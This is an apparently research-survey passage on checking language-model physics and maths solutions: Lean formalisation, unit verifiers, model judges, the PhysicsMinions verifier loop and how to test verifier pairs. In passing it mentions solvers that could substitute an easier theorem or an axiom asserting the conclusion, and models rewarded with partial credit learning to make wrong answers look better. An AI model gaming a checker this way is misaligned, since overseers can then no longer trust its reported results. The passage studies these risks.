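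Vo and colleagues tested the verifier on 274 physics questions with two versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The verifier intervened on 43 questions. It corrected 26 errors by the first version and 27 by the second, and it turned two right answers into wrong ones for each. Accuracy rose from 31.8% to 40.5% for the first version and from 31.0% to 40.2% for the second.

That is a good ratio of repairs to damage, but the verifier fixed only about 14% of the wrong answers. Most of the rest either weren't covered by its stored formulas or fell below its confidence threshold. A current model would probably gain much less, because it would make few mistakes on questions this simple.

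The same test gives more evidence that unit checks add little. One version of the model got the unit right on 89% of the physics questions, but even after the corrections only 40% of its answers were right. It got only 6% right when the answer was in scientific notation. Vo and colleagues suspect that the errors came from wrong formulas, faulty arithmetic and mishandled exponents.

### Stating physics problems in Lean

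Lean needs definitions of physical quantities before it can check a physics solution. *Lean4Physics* presents Lean4PHYS, a framework whose PhysLib library supplies some of them. The library starts from the seven base units of the international system, such as the metre and the second, and gives every quantity a type, such as length or speed. Theorems for particular areas of physics build on these types. Mechanics is the most developed area, while optics, thermodynamics and the others have only foundations.

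The framework also includes 200 problems from textbooks and competitions, restated as theorems. One gives an object's position as 3*t*² − 2*t*, in metres and seconds, and asks for its acceleration and starting velocity. The Lean version lists the formula for motion under constant acceleration as a premise, and the task is to prove that the acceleration is 6 m/s² and the starting velocity −2 m/s. Lean can confirm that these values follow, but not that the formula suits the situation, so one expert writes each statement and at least two others check it.

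Experts also have to decide how much to put into the premises. The formal version of a competition problem about an object moving in a circle with friction includes the horizontal and vertical force equations as premises, along with the formulas for friction and the normal force that follow from them. The theorem is sound, but a solver no longer has to derive the forces, which could be much of the work in the original problem.

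Eight models from 2025 or earlier tried to prove the statements, with 16 attempts each. Giving them PhysLib to read raised the share they proved by an average of 11.88 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 8.5% to 40.5%. But on the 34 hardest problems, six of the eight models did no better with the library. Those problems often need calculus or long symbolic arguments, and unit definitions help little with either.

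### What Lean's error messages add

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model gains from Lean's feedback on logic problems. Each problem gives premises and a statement in ordinary language, and the model must decide whether the statement is true, false or unknown. VeriLogic translates the premises into Lean and has the model try to prove both the statement and its negation. If Lean rejects a proof, the model receives the error message and the remaining goals, and can revise the proof up to three times.

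On six sets of problems, translating the premises into Lean raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 80.7% to 90.0%. Then repairing the proofs with Lean's feedback raised it to 92.6%. In the full system, which also trains the model on Lean's verdicts, feedback raised accuracy by a similar amount, from 93.7% to 96.5%. The full system beat the strongest alternative methods by 1.8 to 6.4 points, depending on the model.

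Lean's feedback added just under three points, and the translation added over nine. These figures come from favourable problems, because Chen and colleagues kept only those whose Lean version compiled. For true and false statements, they also required an existing proof that Lean accepted. This filtering removed hard-to-translate problems before the test.

Feedback also raised the share of translations that compiled from 58.0% to 99.6%. But a translation can compile and still differ in meaning from the original. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an accepted proof doesn't show that the premises were translated faithfully. A failed proof attempt is also weak evidence against a statement, since the model may have missed a valid proof.

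### Consistency checks where no proof is available

Some areas of physics have no settled axioms from which to prove a result. *DualityCert* (Yu, 2026) takes the example of Seiberg duality in quantum field theory, the claim that two theories with different particles and forces describe the same physics at low energies. Lean libraries cover parts of quantum field theory, but Yu knows of no proof assistant that formalises this claim. Physicists accept it largely because the two theories agree on quantities that must match if it is true. DualityCert computes such quantities exactly.

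One of these checks adds up a contribution from every particle in each of two theories and tests whether the totals match. A partner of a force carrier contributes 1, and any other particle contributes (*R* − 1)³, where *R* is its R-charge. In a standard example, the first theory has 8 such partners and 30 particles with *R* = 2/5, so its total is 8 − 30 × 0.216 = 1.52. The second has 3 partners, 20 particles with *R* = 3/5 and 25 with *R* = 4/5, so its total is 3 − 20 × 0.064 − 25 × 0.008 = 1.52. If someone wrote down the wrong force for the second theory, so that it had 8 partners and 30 particles with *R* = 3/5 but the same 25 with *R* = 4/5, its total would be 5.88 and the check would fail.

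This check belongs to a family that compares anomalies, which stay the same at every energy. A second family tests whether each interaction term is allowed and has a total R-charge of 2. A third compares the central charge, a rough measure of how much content a theory has, and a fourth compares a limited list of the particle combinations each theory allows. A claim that passes receives a certificate stating only that the tests found no inconsistency. Yu lists several omissions, including a known anomaly specific to one type of force and quantum corrections to the fourth comparison.

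To test whether models can use such a verifier, Yu damaged 145 certified claims, for example by deleting an interaction or changing an R-charge, and asked models to repair them. Allowing up to five tries, and telling the model only that its last try had failed, raised the success rate over a single try by 8.3 points for DeepSeek-Chat and 7.1 for Qwen-Plus. Naming the failed checks added another 8.7 points for Qwen-Plus but had no detectable effect for DeepSeek-Chat, so detailed feedback, even from a perfectly reliable program, helps only if the model can act on it.

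### Running the reasoning as a program

Checking only a final claim leaves the reasoning behind it unchecked. In *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn the reasoning itself into code. The solver writes its derivation as pseudocode, and a small language model translates this into a Python program. A checker runs the program and tests it using a library of 147 templates for physical laws, which it fills in with the problem's variables.

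Some tests check that laws such as conservation of energy hold, some check that the intermediate values agree with the final answer, and some change an input and check that the output responds as it should. For example, doubling the rod's length should multiply its period by √2. The incorrect simple-pendulum answer passes that test, so catching the error would take an energy test with the correct moment of inertia.

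Yang and colleagues designed this to counter what they call modelling drift, where a solver reasons consistently about the wrong situation. In their example, a ball slides along a horizontal track and then down a curve into an electric field. The model treats the ends of the horizontal track as being at different heights and so gets a negative value for the square of a speed. It then sets the electric field to zero instead of rechecking its assumption about the track. This removes the contradiction but changes the problem, so every later step can be consistent and still describe the wrong situation.

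The code tests therefore supply only part of the training reward. Another part compares the objects, laws and assumptions in the solver's description of the problem with those in a correct description. Training with both parts and a reward for the final answer improved scores by up to 12.2 points on PhysReason, a set of physics problems. The method is only for training, because a verifier facing a new problem would have no correct description to use for comparison, and a model would have to choose which templates apply.

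### A proof checker with a reviewer

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, pair a program with a model so that each makes up for the other's weakness. One language-model session, the worker, writes a solution. A separate session, the reviewer, compares it with the original problem and lists its faults without seeing the worker's private reasoning. For mathematics and formalised physics, a program called Comparator also checks the Lean proof, and the workflow accepts a solution only if it passes both this check and the review.

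Comparator guards against accepting proofs that don't solve the problem. It confirms that the submitted theorem is identical to a trusted statement, so the worker can't substitute an easier one. It also limits which axioms the proof may use, since a worker could otherwise add an axiom that asserts the conclusion. Lean's core program then checks the proof itself.

In physics, the workflow must first produce the trusted statement. A model separates the laws, the given values, any earlier results and the claim to prove, then writes them in Lean. If the libraries lack a definition, the model writes one. A reviewer compares the Lean statement with the original problem and rejects it if it omits a law or a value from a figure, is true by definition, or assumes the answer. Once the statement passes, the worker can't change it.

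That list covers many bad translations, but not laws used outside the range in which they hold. The reviewer would have to notice for itself that ½*mv*² is wrong for the fast electron. If it missed the error, Comparator would confirm a valid proof of the wrong speed.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the workflow solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 30 out of 30 on the physics olympiad's theory problems. On Lean-Eval, a set of research-level theorems, it proved 251 of 304, while GPT-5.6's official entry proved 112. The mathematics results are strong evidence for the whole workflow. The physics score is weaker evidence for the Lean check, because a language model graded the answers using the official marking scheme, with people reviewing the grades, and because GPT-5.6 Sol came close to full marks without the workflow.

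### Rules first, then a judge

A simpler pairing is possible when the correct answer is known. In *P1-VL* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues train a model on physics problems with a grader that first applies rules, including algebra with SymPy. The rules can show that 2π√(2*L*/3*g*) and √(8π²*L*/3*g*) are the same answer. If the rules find no match, a language model judges whether the two answers are equivalent.

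The judge can accept correct answers that the rules reject, but it can also accept wrong ones. At the error rates Gupta and Joshi report for MATH-500, adding a model judge as a fallback would cut false rejections from about 10% to under 2%, if the judge's errors were independent of the rules' errors. But it would raise false acceptances from zero to about a third. The judge in P1-VL may do better, but it can only add to the wrong answers that the rules accept.

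P1-VL also has the solver leave the unit out of its final answer. This makes matching easier, but a solution that arrives at 5 kilometres would match a reference answer of 5 metres.

*Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) computes its training reward from rules alone, which accept the correct multiple-choice letter, a number within 1% of the reference or an equivalent formula. For evaluation, it uses both these rules and a more lenient language-model judge. The two scores differed by 4.7 points on 500 olympiad problems.

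Yang also tried giving partial credit for correct units, respect for conservation laws and good formatting. The model trained this way scored 4.9 to 8.9 points lower on three of four open-ended benchmarks and about the same on the fourth. Yang's explanation is that partial credit mostly changes the ranking among wrong answers, so the model learns to make them look better. Axiomatic World Modeling also gives partial credit, apparently with better results. One likely reason is that its tests run the solver's reasoning on the particular problem, which makes them harder to pass on form alone. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different models and data.

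### Is the verifier or its input at fault?

Yin argues that verification failures come from what the verifier is given to check, and rarely from the verifier itself. The main evidence is a mathematics system in which a language model splits a problem into parts, a SymPy program checks them, and the model combines the results. The program passed all 42 of its own tests, but the system solved only 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 each time.

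Yin found several causes of failure: the model sometimes gave the program the wrong subproblem, changed the answer after the last check, or wrote a faulty condition for the program to test. These explanations are convincing, but the experiment could show only harm because the model had no errors for a verifier to fix.

Most of the programs above fit the argument. Lean can't detect a mistranslated premise, and SymPy accepts the wrong period if the solver supplies the wrong equation. DualityCert would certify an exact copy of the first theory as its partner, because everything matches, so Yu added a rule that rejects copies. The two errors that Vo and colleagues' verifier introduced probably came from a wrong formula or a misread value, though the causes aren't reported. Nusrat's two programs likewise agreed on a wrong rule because their shared specification misstated it.

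Model judges, by contrast, can fail in ways that better input would not fix. Yang graded the same answers with two judges, using the same references and prompts, and some scores differed by up to 37 points. On one benchmark, switching judges reversed the order of two models. GPT-6 Luna also missed a dose correction on worksheets that contained everything it needed to find the error.

Who writes a program's input therefore matters most. Yin counts a source as independent only if its errors are unrelated to those of the system under test, which rules out a second language model. By that standard, the three experts behind each Lean4PHYS statement are a good but expensive source. The Humanize workflow is cheaper because models both write and review its physics statements, but if they share a misconception about which law applies, Lean will confirm a result based on it.

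## Running the two verifiers in sequence

A second verifier can catch errors that the first one missed. How much it helps depends partly on which verifier runs first, what feedback the solver gets after a rejection, and when the system stops. PhysicsMinions uses a short loop that determines all three.

### The loop in PhysicsMinions

Before the loop starts, a separate part of the system turns any diagrams into a text description, and the solver writes a first solution. Each round then has up to four steps:

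1. The solver rereads its solution and improves it.
2. The Physics-Verifier checks the solution. After a FAIL, the solver revises the solution using the bug report, and the round ends without the General-Verifier.
3. After a PASS, the General-Verifier checks the solution. If it finds a fault, the solver revises the solution using the new report, and the round ends.
4. If the solution passes both checks, the system counts one clean round.

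The system accepts a solution after two clean rounds in a row. After two failed rounds in a row, the solver discards its solution and writes a new one from the same description of the diagrams, so a misread graph can spoil every attempt. The loop runs for at most five rounds.

Every revised solution goes back to the Physics-Verifier, even if only the General-Verifier rejected the previous version. This is sensible because revising a derivation can introduce a new unit error.

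*SciAgent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop for olympiad mathematics, where a solution must pass a set number of reviews. Its physics system also has just one reviewer, so it doesn't separate physics checks from general ones.

### What the published description leaves open

Yu and colleagues describe the loop in prose, a flow diagram and pseudocode, and the three versions differ in ways that affect the result.

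In the pseudocode, the solver's improvement step starts every round, including the round after a clean one. The solver can therefore change a solution that has just passed both verifiers, and the version the system accepts may have passed each verifier only once. In the flow diagram, a solution with one clean round goes straight back to the verifiers, so they check the same text twice. The second check can catch an error that the first missed. If the solver edits the solution between checks, it can introduce an error that the verifiers have only one chance to catch.

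The versions also differ on when the solver starts a new solution. In the prose and the pseudocode, it does so at the second failure in a row, but in the diagram, only after more than two. In the pseudocode, the solver revises its solution after the second failure, but the revision is immediately discarded.

None of the versions specifies what the system returns if it reaches the limit without accepting a solution. This could happen often. If each round has a 50% chance of being clean, 13 of the 32 equally likely five-round sequences never have two clean rounds in a row, so the loop would end without an accepted solution 41% of the time. With an 80% chance, the figure falls to 6%.

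If the last two rounds both failed, returning the latest solution, which is the obvious choice, would mean returning a new one that neither verifier has read. Samanta and colleagues' safeguard of returning the first answer would at least avoid this. A second restart is also useless under the limit, because it can't happen before the end of round four and acceptance takes two more rounds.

Anyone who rebuilds the system has to settle these points. Luo and colleagues later ran PhysicsMinions on their P1-VL model, raising its average olympiad score from 39.3 to 40.9.

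### A solution with two errors

The example in which each verifier caught a different error comes from *Champagne!*, a theory problem from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. In part A.6, contestants work out how quickly champagne in a glass loses its dissolved carbon dioxide. Bubbles form at *N* points on the bottom, and each point releases *f* bubbles per second. The bubbles take in more gas as they rise, then carry it out of the liquid.

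Earlier parts of the problem supply two results. The radius of a bubble grows at a rate

*q* = *K*(*RT*/*P*)(*c* − *c*₀),

where *c* is the concentration of dissolved gas, *c*₀ is its equilibrium value, *R* is the gas constant, *T* and *P* are the temperature and pressure, and *K* is a constant in metres per second. If *q* stays constant, a bubble that rises through a height *H* reaches a radius *a* given by *a*³ = 27*qηH*/(2*ρg*), where *η* is the viscosity of the liquid and *ρ* its density. Multiplying the volume of one bubble by *Nf* gives the rate at which gas leaves. The excess concentration then decays exponentially, with a characteristic time

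*τ* = *ρgV*/(18π*NfηKH*),

where *V* is the volume of the liquid.

The solver's formula for *τ* had *k* in place of *K*. The only *k* in the problem's data is Henry's constant, which relates a gas's pressure to its dissolved concentration and has units of moles per cubic metre per pascal. With that constant in the denominator, *τ* would not be in seconds, which would explain the unit error the Physics-Verifier reported.

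After the solver corrected the symbol, the General-Verifier flagged the derivation of the amount of gas in a bubble. The solver had used the formula for *a*, which assumes a constant growth rate *q*, but *q* depends on the concentration, which falls over time. The solver redid the derivation and received the full 1.1 points. The same model, Intern-S1, scored 0.2 without the system.

The objection seems to be only partly right, because the official solution uses the same formula for *a* and then lets *q* change with the concentration. This works because the growth rate hardly changes while any one bubble rises. A bubble takes about 1.6 seconds to rise 10 cm, while *τ* is about 14 minutes for a 200 ml glass filled to that height with 100 points releasing bubbles. A verifier that rejected every use of the formula would reject the official solution. The solver may have combined the two results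 incorrectly in some other way, in which case the report was useful mainly because it sent the solver back to the right part of the derivation.

Correct units alone would have earned few points. IPhO awards 0.2 points for the final formula, even if its numerical factor is wrong or missing, and the other 0.9 for the steps that lead to it.

The case also doesn't quite fit the pseudocode. The solution failed the Physics-Verifier and then the General-Verifier, which makes two failures in a row, so the solver should have started again instead of revising. Either there was a round without a failure in between, or the system followed the flow diagram.

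### Which verifier should go first

If a solution needs both verifiers' approval, either order gives the same verdict in a single pass, as long as both verifiers read the same text and neither sees the other's result. The order does affect how much compute is used, because the second verifier only has to run on solutions the first one accepts.

Suppose the first verifier costs *c*₁ per check and passes a share *p*₁ of candidates, and the second costs *c*₂. The average cost per candidate is

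*c*₁ + *p*₁*c*₂.

Suppose a domain verifier uses 1 unit of compute per candidate and passes 78% of candidates, while a general verifier uses 5 units and passes 66%. If the second verifier checks only candidates that pass the first, running the domain verifier first uses an average of 1 + 0.78 × 5 = 4.9 units per candidate. Running the general verifier first uses 5 + 0.66 × 1 = 5.66 units, and running both on every candidate uses 6.

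Running the verifier that uses less compute per rejection first reduces total compute. Compute per rejection is a verifier's compute per candidate divided by the share of candidates it rejects. Here that is 1/0.22, or about 4.5 compute units, for the domain verifier and 5/0.34, or about 14.7, for the general one. The domain verifier should go first unless it rejects fewer than about 7% of candidates. A model that checks only units of measurement could easily fall below that, since strong solvers rarely make unit errors. A short program that does the same check uses so little compute that it should nearly always go first.

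In a revision loop, the order also determines which fault the system reports to the solver first. Suppose a solution has a physics error and a gap in its logic. A system that runs the physics verifier first and stops at the first failure reports only the physics error. The solver fixes it, and the General-Verifier finds the gap in the next round. The pseudocode discards the solution after this second failure, even though the solver might have fixed the gap too.

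Running both verifiers every time would put both faults in one report. If a revision takes *r* units, finding and fixing both faults would take 6 + *r* units, compared with 7 + 2*r* for the sequence. For a solution with only a physics error, though, stopping early takes 1 + *r* units instead of 6 + *r*. The better choice depends on how often the two kinds of error occur together, which Yu and colleagues don't report. A compromise is to stop early but count failures separately for each verifier, so that two different faults don't trigger a restart.

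Requiring more clean rounds also uses more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). On the champagne question, Yu and colleagues found that requiring three clean rounds used about 1.9 times as many tokens as requiring two, and requiring five used about 3.2 times as many as requiring two. If the five-round limit still applied when five clean rounds were required, a single failed round would have ruled out acceptance.

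### Other ways to join the verdicts

Requiring both verifiers to approve a solution is the strictest rule. A system could also accept a solution that passes either one, or send disagreements to a person. With the same pass rates and independent verdicts, 100 candidates would fare as follows.

| Rule | Accepted | Sent to a person | Runs of the general verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must pass, domain verifier first | 51 | 0 | 78 |
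| Either may pass, domain verifier first | 93 | 0 | 22 |
| Both must pass, disagreements go to a person | 51 | 41 | 100 |

Accepting a solution when either verifier approves it takes little compute and rejects fewer correct solutions than requiring both approvals. This makes sense when both verifiers check the same thing. The grader in P1-VL works this way, using rules and a model judge that both check whether an answer matches the reference. But a domain verifier and a general verifier check different things. The Physics-Verifier would pass a solution that leaves out half the problem, so its approval can't make up for a rejection by the General-Verifier.

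Majority voting has a similar weakness. With two verifiers, a vote can only be unanimous or tied. Adding a second general verifier would break ties, but the two general verifiers could outvote the domain-specific one when only it had detected a physics error. Voting is better suited to combining repeated runs of one verifier, while the system still requires a pass from both the general and the domain-specific verifier. Even then the gain may be small, since Samanta and colleagues found that a majority of nine verdicts from the same model was hardly better than a single verdict.

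A person can settle disagreements between the verifiers on their merits, but the workload is hard to predict from the pass rates alone. The two verifiers could disagree on anywhere from 12 to 56 of the 100 candidates. If their verdicts were independent, they would disagree on about 41, but the real number is probably lower because a badly flawed solution tends to fail both checks. This rule also requires running both verifiers on every candidate, because stopping at the first failure would leave some disagreements undetected. The person never sees wrong solutions that both verifiers pass.

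### Whether the second verifier should know the first verdict

Telling the General-Verifier that the physics has already passed a check could make it miss physics errors it would otherwise have caught, even if it helps the verifier focus on the logic.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models treat such information when they look for security flaws in code. They took pairs of functions, one flawed and one repaired, and gave models notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes were true. Others falsely stated that a flawed function contained the missing safety check, or that a repaired function still lacked it. For example, a note on a flawed function might state that line 12 checks a value when that line only returns an error code. A model could disprove any false note by reading the function.

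False assurances did more harm than false alarms. The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because they made the model look for the safety check, which it then found. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

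Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points, while false alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any.

The models could often have caught the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Much of the problem was that it didn't check assurances unless asked.

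If the sequence stops at the first failure, the second verifier runs only on solutions that passed the first. Any message to it about the first verdict is therefore an assurance that the solution passed. PhysicsMinions avoids giving this assurance because the General-Verifier's prompt doesn't mention the Physics-Verifier.

If the second verifier needs the first one's findings, a warning in the prompt may not be enough. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions. On a new set, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. A separate call that checked every claim and listed the refuted ones worked better, raising detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% in a test on 300 new pairs. For a second model, qwen-plus, the rise from 78% to 84% was not statistically significant.

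The evidence comes from short pieces of code, and most of the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off. The standard prompt also described the analysis as exact for the function's code, which probably made the models more likely to trust it. A verifier reading a physics solution might be more sceptical of another model's verdict. Still, hiding the first verdict takes no extra work and keeps the second check more independent.

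### Dividing the work by goal or by scope

Two checks can also cover a step's goal and its reasoning, rather than physics and general reasoning. *STAR-PólyaMath* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics system that writes a plan, usually of six to ten steps, and checks each step as it goes. One verifier applies two tests, and a step must pass both. The Goal Gate compares what the step was supposed to achieve with what it delivered, and the Logic Gate checks whether the reasoning is correct.

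The Goal Gate catches valid arguments for the wrong claim. If a step is supposed to prove that two conditions are equivalent, but the solver proves only that the first implies the second, the step fails even if every line is correct. PhysicsMinions puts both kinds of test in the General-Verifier, as its coarse and fine checks. STAR-PólyaMath has no counterpart to the Physics-Verifier.

Its verifier can also accept a step, challenge it, send the solver back to the earlier step that caused an error, or propose a new plan. Going back to the source of an error avoids patching the later steps one at a time. When Wu and colleagues disabled both going back and replanning in a version that used GPT-5.2, its score on the 2025 Putnam contest fell from 91.67% to 37.50%.

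The solver labels each claim by how it should be checked. For claims labelled as verified by code, the verifier checks that the program and its reported output make sense, but doesn't rerun long calculations. This label is another assurance, so Liu and Gao's results are a reason for caution. The risk is smaller in proofs, where 83% to 86% of claims had the label that requires a full review.

*Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) divides the checks by scope. Its system for theoretical physics keeps a ledger, a permanent record of every assumption, derivation and calculation. Each entry lists the earlier entries it relies on. In a step review, the verifier sees one entry and those it relies on, and tries to confirm the result in a different way. In a full review, a verifier reads the whole ledger, working from the answer back to the problem. It looks for missing steps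 and unrecorded assumptions, and recalculates some of the important quantities.

The full review can catch contradictions between distant steps, as in the electron solution that assumes a low speed and later gets 0.626*c*. If the later entry doesn't list the assumption, the step reviewer never receives it, but the full reviewer receives both entries. The ledger also makes the contradiction easier to notice, because the solver has to record the range over which its results should hold.

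One weakness is that the solver chooses which steps get their own review. If it wrongly treats a formula as routine, it is unlikely to request a check, so the full review may be the only chance to catch the mistake.

Solver Agent has a stricter rule for changes than PhysicsMinions. It withholds the answer until the full review approves it, and any later change to the solution cancels that approval. This rule would be simple to add to the PhysicsMinions pseudocode by resetting the count to zero if the solver edits a solution after a clean round. Morgensztern and colleagues describe their system as more reliable than ordinary chat interfaces, but they base this on their experience using it on string theory problems, not on a measured comparison.

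### When the bug report is wrong

The revision prompt in PhysicsMinions states that an objection may be mistaken, so the solver can keep the disputed step and explain it more clearly. In the champagne problem, for example, the solver could add that the growth rate barely changes while one bubble rises.

The solver can't reply to the verifier directly, so it adds its explanation to the solution, which the verifiers read in the next round. The published procedure doesn't give them their earlier reports. This keeps an earlier verdict from influencing the next one, but a verifier may still repeat its mistake. If a round wrongly fails a correct solution 10% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, the solution fails its first two rounds only 1% of the time. If the explanation never changes a wrong verdict, the solution fails both rounds 10% of the time, and the solver discards a correct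 solution each time.

STAR-PólyaMath has the solver and verifier debate for up to five rounds, and both keep a record of the exchange. If they still disagree, a third model, the Meta-Strategist, takes over the dispute. It has a record of all earlier attempts at the problem and can have them continue, go back to an earlier step, make a new plan or give up.

The debate seems to help. When Wu and colleagues removed the solver's chance to defend a step at length, the GPT-5.2 version's score fell from 91.67% to 75.00% on the Putnam and from 75.00% to 41.67% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The olympiad result is imprecise because there were only six problems, each attempted four times. Removing only the Meta-Strategist's memory lowered the olympiad score more than removing the Meta-Strategist altogether (to 25.00% against 33.33%), which suggests that differences of about eight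 points could be noise. The olympiad drop without the debate was four times as large. These drops don't show how often the verifier was wrong, because debate can also help the solver understand a valid objection.

Contesting a report has its own risk, since a confident explanation can persuade a verifier to accept an error. The Meta-Strategist's instructions partly guard against this by telling it to treat a long dispute as a sign that the plan is probably wrong. In one contest problem, the solver kept trying to prove a bound of 3/4. After the verifier raised a challenge and three attempts ran out of time, the Meta-Strategist concluded that the bound was false and ruled out further attempts to prove it. The next plan led to the correct answer, 1/2.

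In Solver Agent, the solver can't overrule a rejection. It has to replace the rejected entry and redo any work that relied on it. The original entry and the reviewer's reasons stay in the ledger, so a researcher can check whether the reviewer made a mistake and step in. A program could settle disputes about units or arithmetic without a debate.

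## Measuring the pair before relying on it

A second verifier is worth running if it catches errors that the first one misses, but a score for the whole system can't show whether it does. When a solver with two verifiers does better on an exam, the improvement may come from either verifier, from the revisions or from the extra time to think. It is more direct to give both verifiers the same solutions and record which errors each one catches.

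### Building the test set

The most realistic test items are the solver's own mistakes. The solver attempts problems with known answers, and people who know the subject find the wrong step in each failed solution. They should also read some solutions that reach the right answer, since errors can cancel out. A strong solver makes few mistakes, however, and some kinds may hardly appear.

A tester can fill the gaps with planted errors by taking a correct solution, changing one step and carrying the change through to the end. In the rod problem, for example, the tester could put the centre of mass at the far end of the rod, which shortens the calculated period from 1.64 to 1.16 seconds. The tester also keeps the original solution in the set, because a verifier that rejected everything would get a perfect score on a set with no correct solutions.

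Before running the verifiers, people label each error by kind. The simplest scheme separates subject errors, which take knowledge of the field to notice, from reasoning errors, which a careful outsider could find. Finer labels such as "wrong constant" or "missing sub-answer" are more useful for improving a checklist. Two people should label each item separately, because the boundaries between categories are unclear, as they were for GPT-4o on CMPhysBench. Solutions with both kinds of error need their own category.

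Both verifiers then check every solution, and neither sees the other's verdict. Logs from a working system can't replace this step if the system stops at the first failure, because the second verifier never checks the solutions that the first one rejected. Each verifier should also check each solution twice, to show how often its verdict changes. Someone also has to read the verifiers' reasons, because a verifier can correctly reject a wrong solution but cite an error that isn't there, which makes its bug report useless.

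The last step is to count, for each kind of error, how many both verifiers caught, how many only one caught and how many neither caught. The verifiers' separate catch rates don't determine how many errors both miss. If each catches 50 of 100 errors, the number both miss could be anything from 0 to 50.

### Why planted errors may be too easy

Someone has to think of an error before planting it, so planted errors tend to be ones people already know to look for. They also tend to be large, as most were in Nusrat's medical-physics test.

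Reasoning models often check their work as they go, so the natural errors left in a finished solution, unlike planted ones, are those the solver didn't notice. A verifier that runs on the same model, or a similar one, is likely to overlook many of them too.

A planted error can still be hard to find, like the misstated rules that Gull and colleagues put into solutions with correct answers. The tester can also take errors that solvers have made, such as the missing factor in the particle-decay problem, and plant them in solutions to similar problems.

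The safest approach is to compare a verifier's catch rates for natural and planted errors of the same kind. If it catches 95% of planted formula errors but only 60% of natural ones, 60% is the better forecast of its catch rate in use. The planted set is still good for comparing two versions of a prompt.

### How many items the test needs

A verifier that misses no errors in a small test may still miss a fair number later. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* items that contain errors is (1 − *m*)^*n*. For a miss rate of 5% and 60 such items, that is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so a perfect result on 60 items is still compatible with a miss rate of about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate after a test with no misses is 3/*n*, so showing that a verifier misses fewer than 1% of errors takes about 300 items without a miss.

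These numbers apply to each kind of error separately. A test with 300 reasoning errors and 14 unit errors gives little information about how well a verifier catches unit errors, because one that caught all 14 could still have a miss rate as high as 19%.

The items should also come from many problems. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) finds that when Qwen2.5 models write a group of solutions to each problem, a verifier's errors cluster within groups. The cause may be the verifier or just the difficulty of some problems, but either way, ten solutions to one problem give less information than one solution to each of ten problems.

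A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much less. If each problem supplies *k* solutions and the verifier's errors on them have an average correlation *ρ*, then *n* solutions are worth

*n* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With 60 solutions, six per problem and a correlation of 0.4, the test is worth 20 independent items. A perfect result would then leave room for a miss rate of about 14%.

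### A worked example

In an invented example, a solver writes 1,000 candidates, of which 400 are correct, 200 contain a subject error and 400 contain a reasoning error. The domain verifier catches 80% of the subject errors and 10% of the reasoning errors. The general verifier catches 20% of the subject errors and 70% of the reasoning errors. Each wrongly rejects 5% of the correct candidates. Within each group, the two verifiers' mistakes are independent.

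The domain verifier misses 20% of the 200 subject errors, and the general verifier misses 80% of those, so both miss 200 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32. The same calculation for the reasoning errors gives 400 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 108.

| Candidates | Both reject | Only domain rejects | Only general rejects | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 correct | 1 | 19 | 19 | 361 |
| 200 with a subject error | 32 | 128 | 8 | 32 |
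| 400 with a reasoning error | 28 | 12 | 252 | 108 |

If a candidate needs both verifiers' approval, the system accepts 361 correct candidates and 140 wrong ones, a precision of 361/501, or 72.1%. The solver alone is right 40% of the time, so the verifier gain, as Lu and colleagues define it, is 32 percentage points.

The pair is better than either verifier alone, but it uses two checks, so a fairer comparison is with the general verifier run twice. If the two runs err independently within each group, 200 × 0.8² = 128 subject errors and 400 × 0.3² = 36 reasoning errors get through. If the second run always repeats the first verdict, the same errors get through as with one run.

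| Arrangement | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 400 | 600 | 40.0% |
| Domain verifier alone | 380 | 400 | 48.7% |
| General verifier alone | 380 | 280 | 57.6% |
| General verifier twice, independent errors | 361 | 164 | 68.8% |
| General verifier twice, identical errors | 380 | 280 | 57.6% |
| Domain and general verifiers | 361 | 140 | 72.1% |

The domain verifier therefore adds between 3.3 and 14.5 points more than a second general run, depending on how often the general verifier repeats its errors. In Samanta and colleagues' experiment, nine verdicts from one model were hardly better than one, which suggests that repeated runs of real verifiers often give nearly identical verdicts. But if the runs were independent, the domain verifier would have to catch more than 65% of subject errors to beat the second general run.

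The pair passes only 24 fewer wrong candidates than two independent general runs, and an advantage that small is hard to confirm. Even with all 600 wrong candidates in the test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 12, and detecting it reliably would take roughly 1,500 wrong candidates. Counting subject errors and reasoning errors separately is much more informative. The pair passes only 32 subject errors, compared with 128 for the two general runs, but it passes more reasoning errors, 108 compared with 36.

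### What complementary means

Overall, the domain verifier misses 400 of the 600 wrong candidates (66.7%), and the general verifier misses 280 (46.7%). If these misses were unrelated, the two verifiers would share about 187 misses (600 × 0.667 × 0.467), but they share 140.

The difference arises because the domain verifier mostly lets through the errors that the general verifier is good at catching. Of the 400 wrong candidates that pass the domain verifier, 360 have reasoning errors. The general verifier therefore passes only 35% of this group, compared with 46.7% of all wrong candidates. Two verifiers are complementary when fewer errors get past both than their overall pass rates predict.

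By the same test, two runs of the same verifier are not complementary, because they tend to miss the same errors. If the general verifier's overall misses were unrelated across two runs, 131 wrong candidates would pass both. Even when its errors are independent within each group, 164 pass both, because subject errors are hard for it each time.

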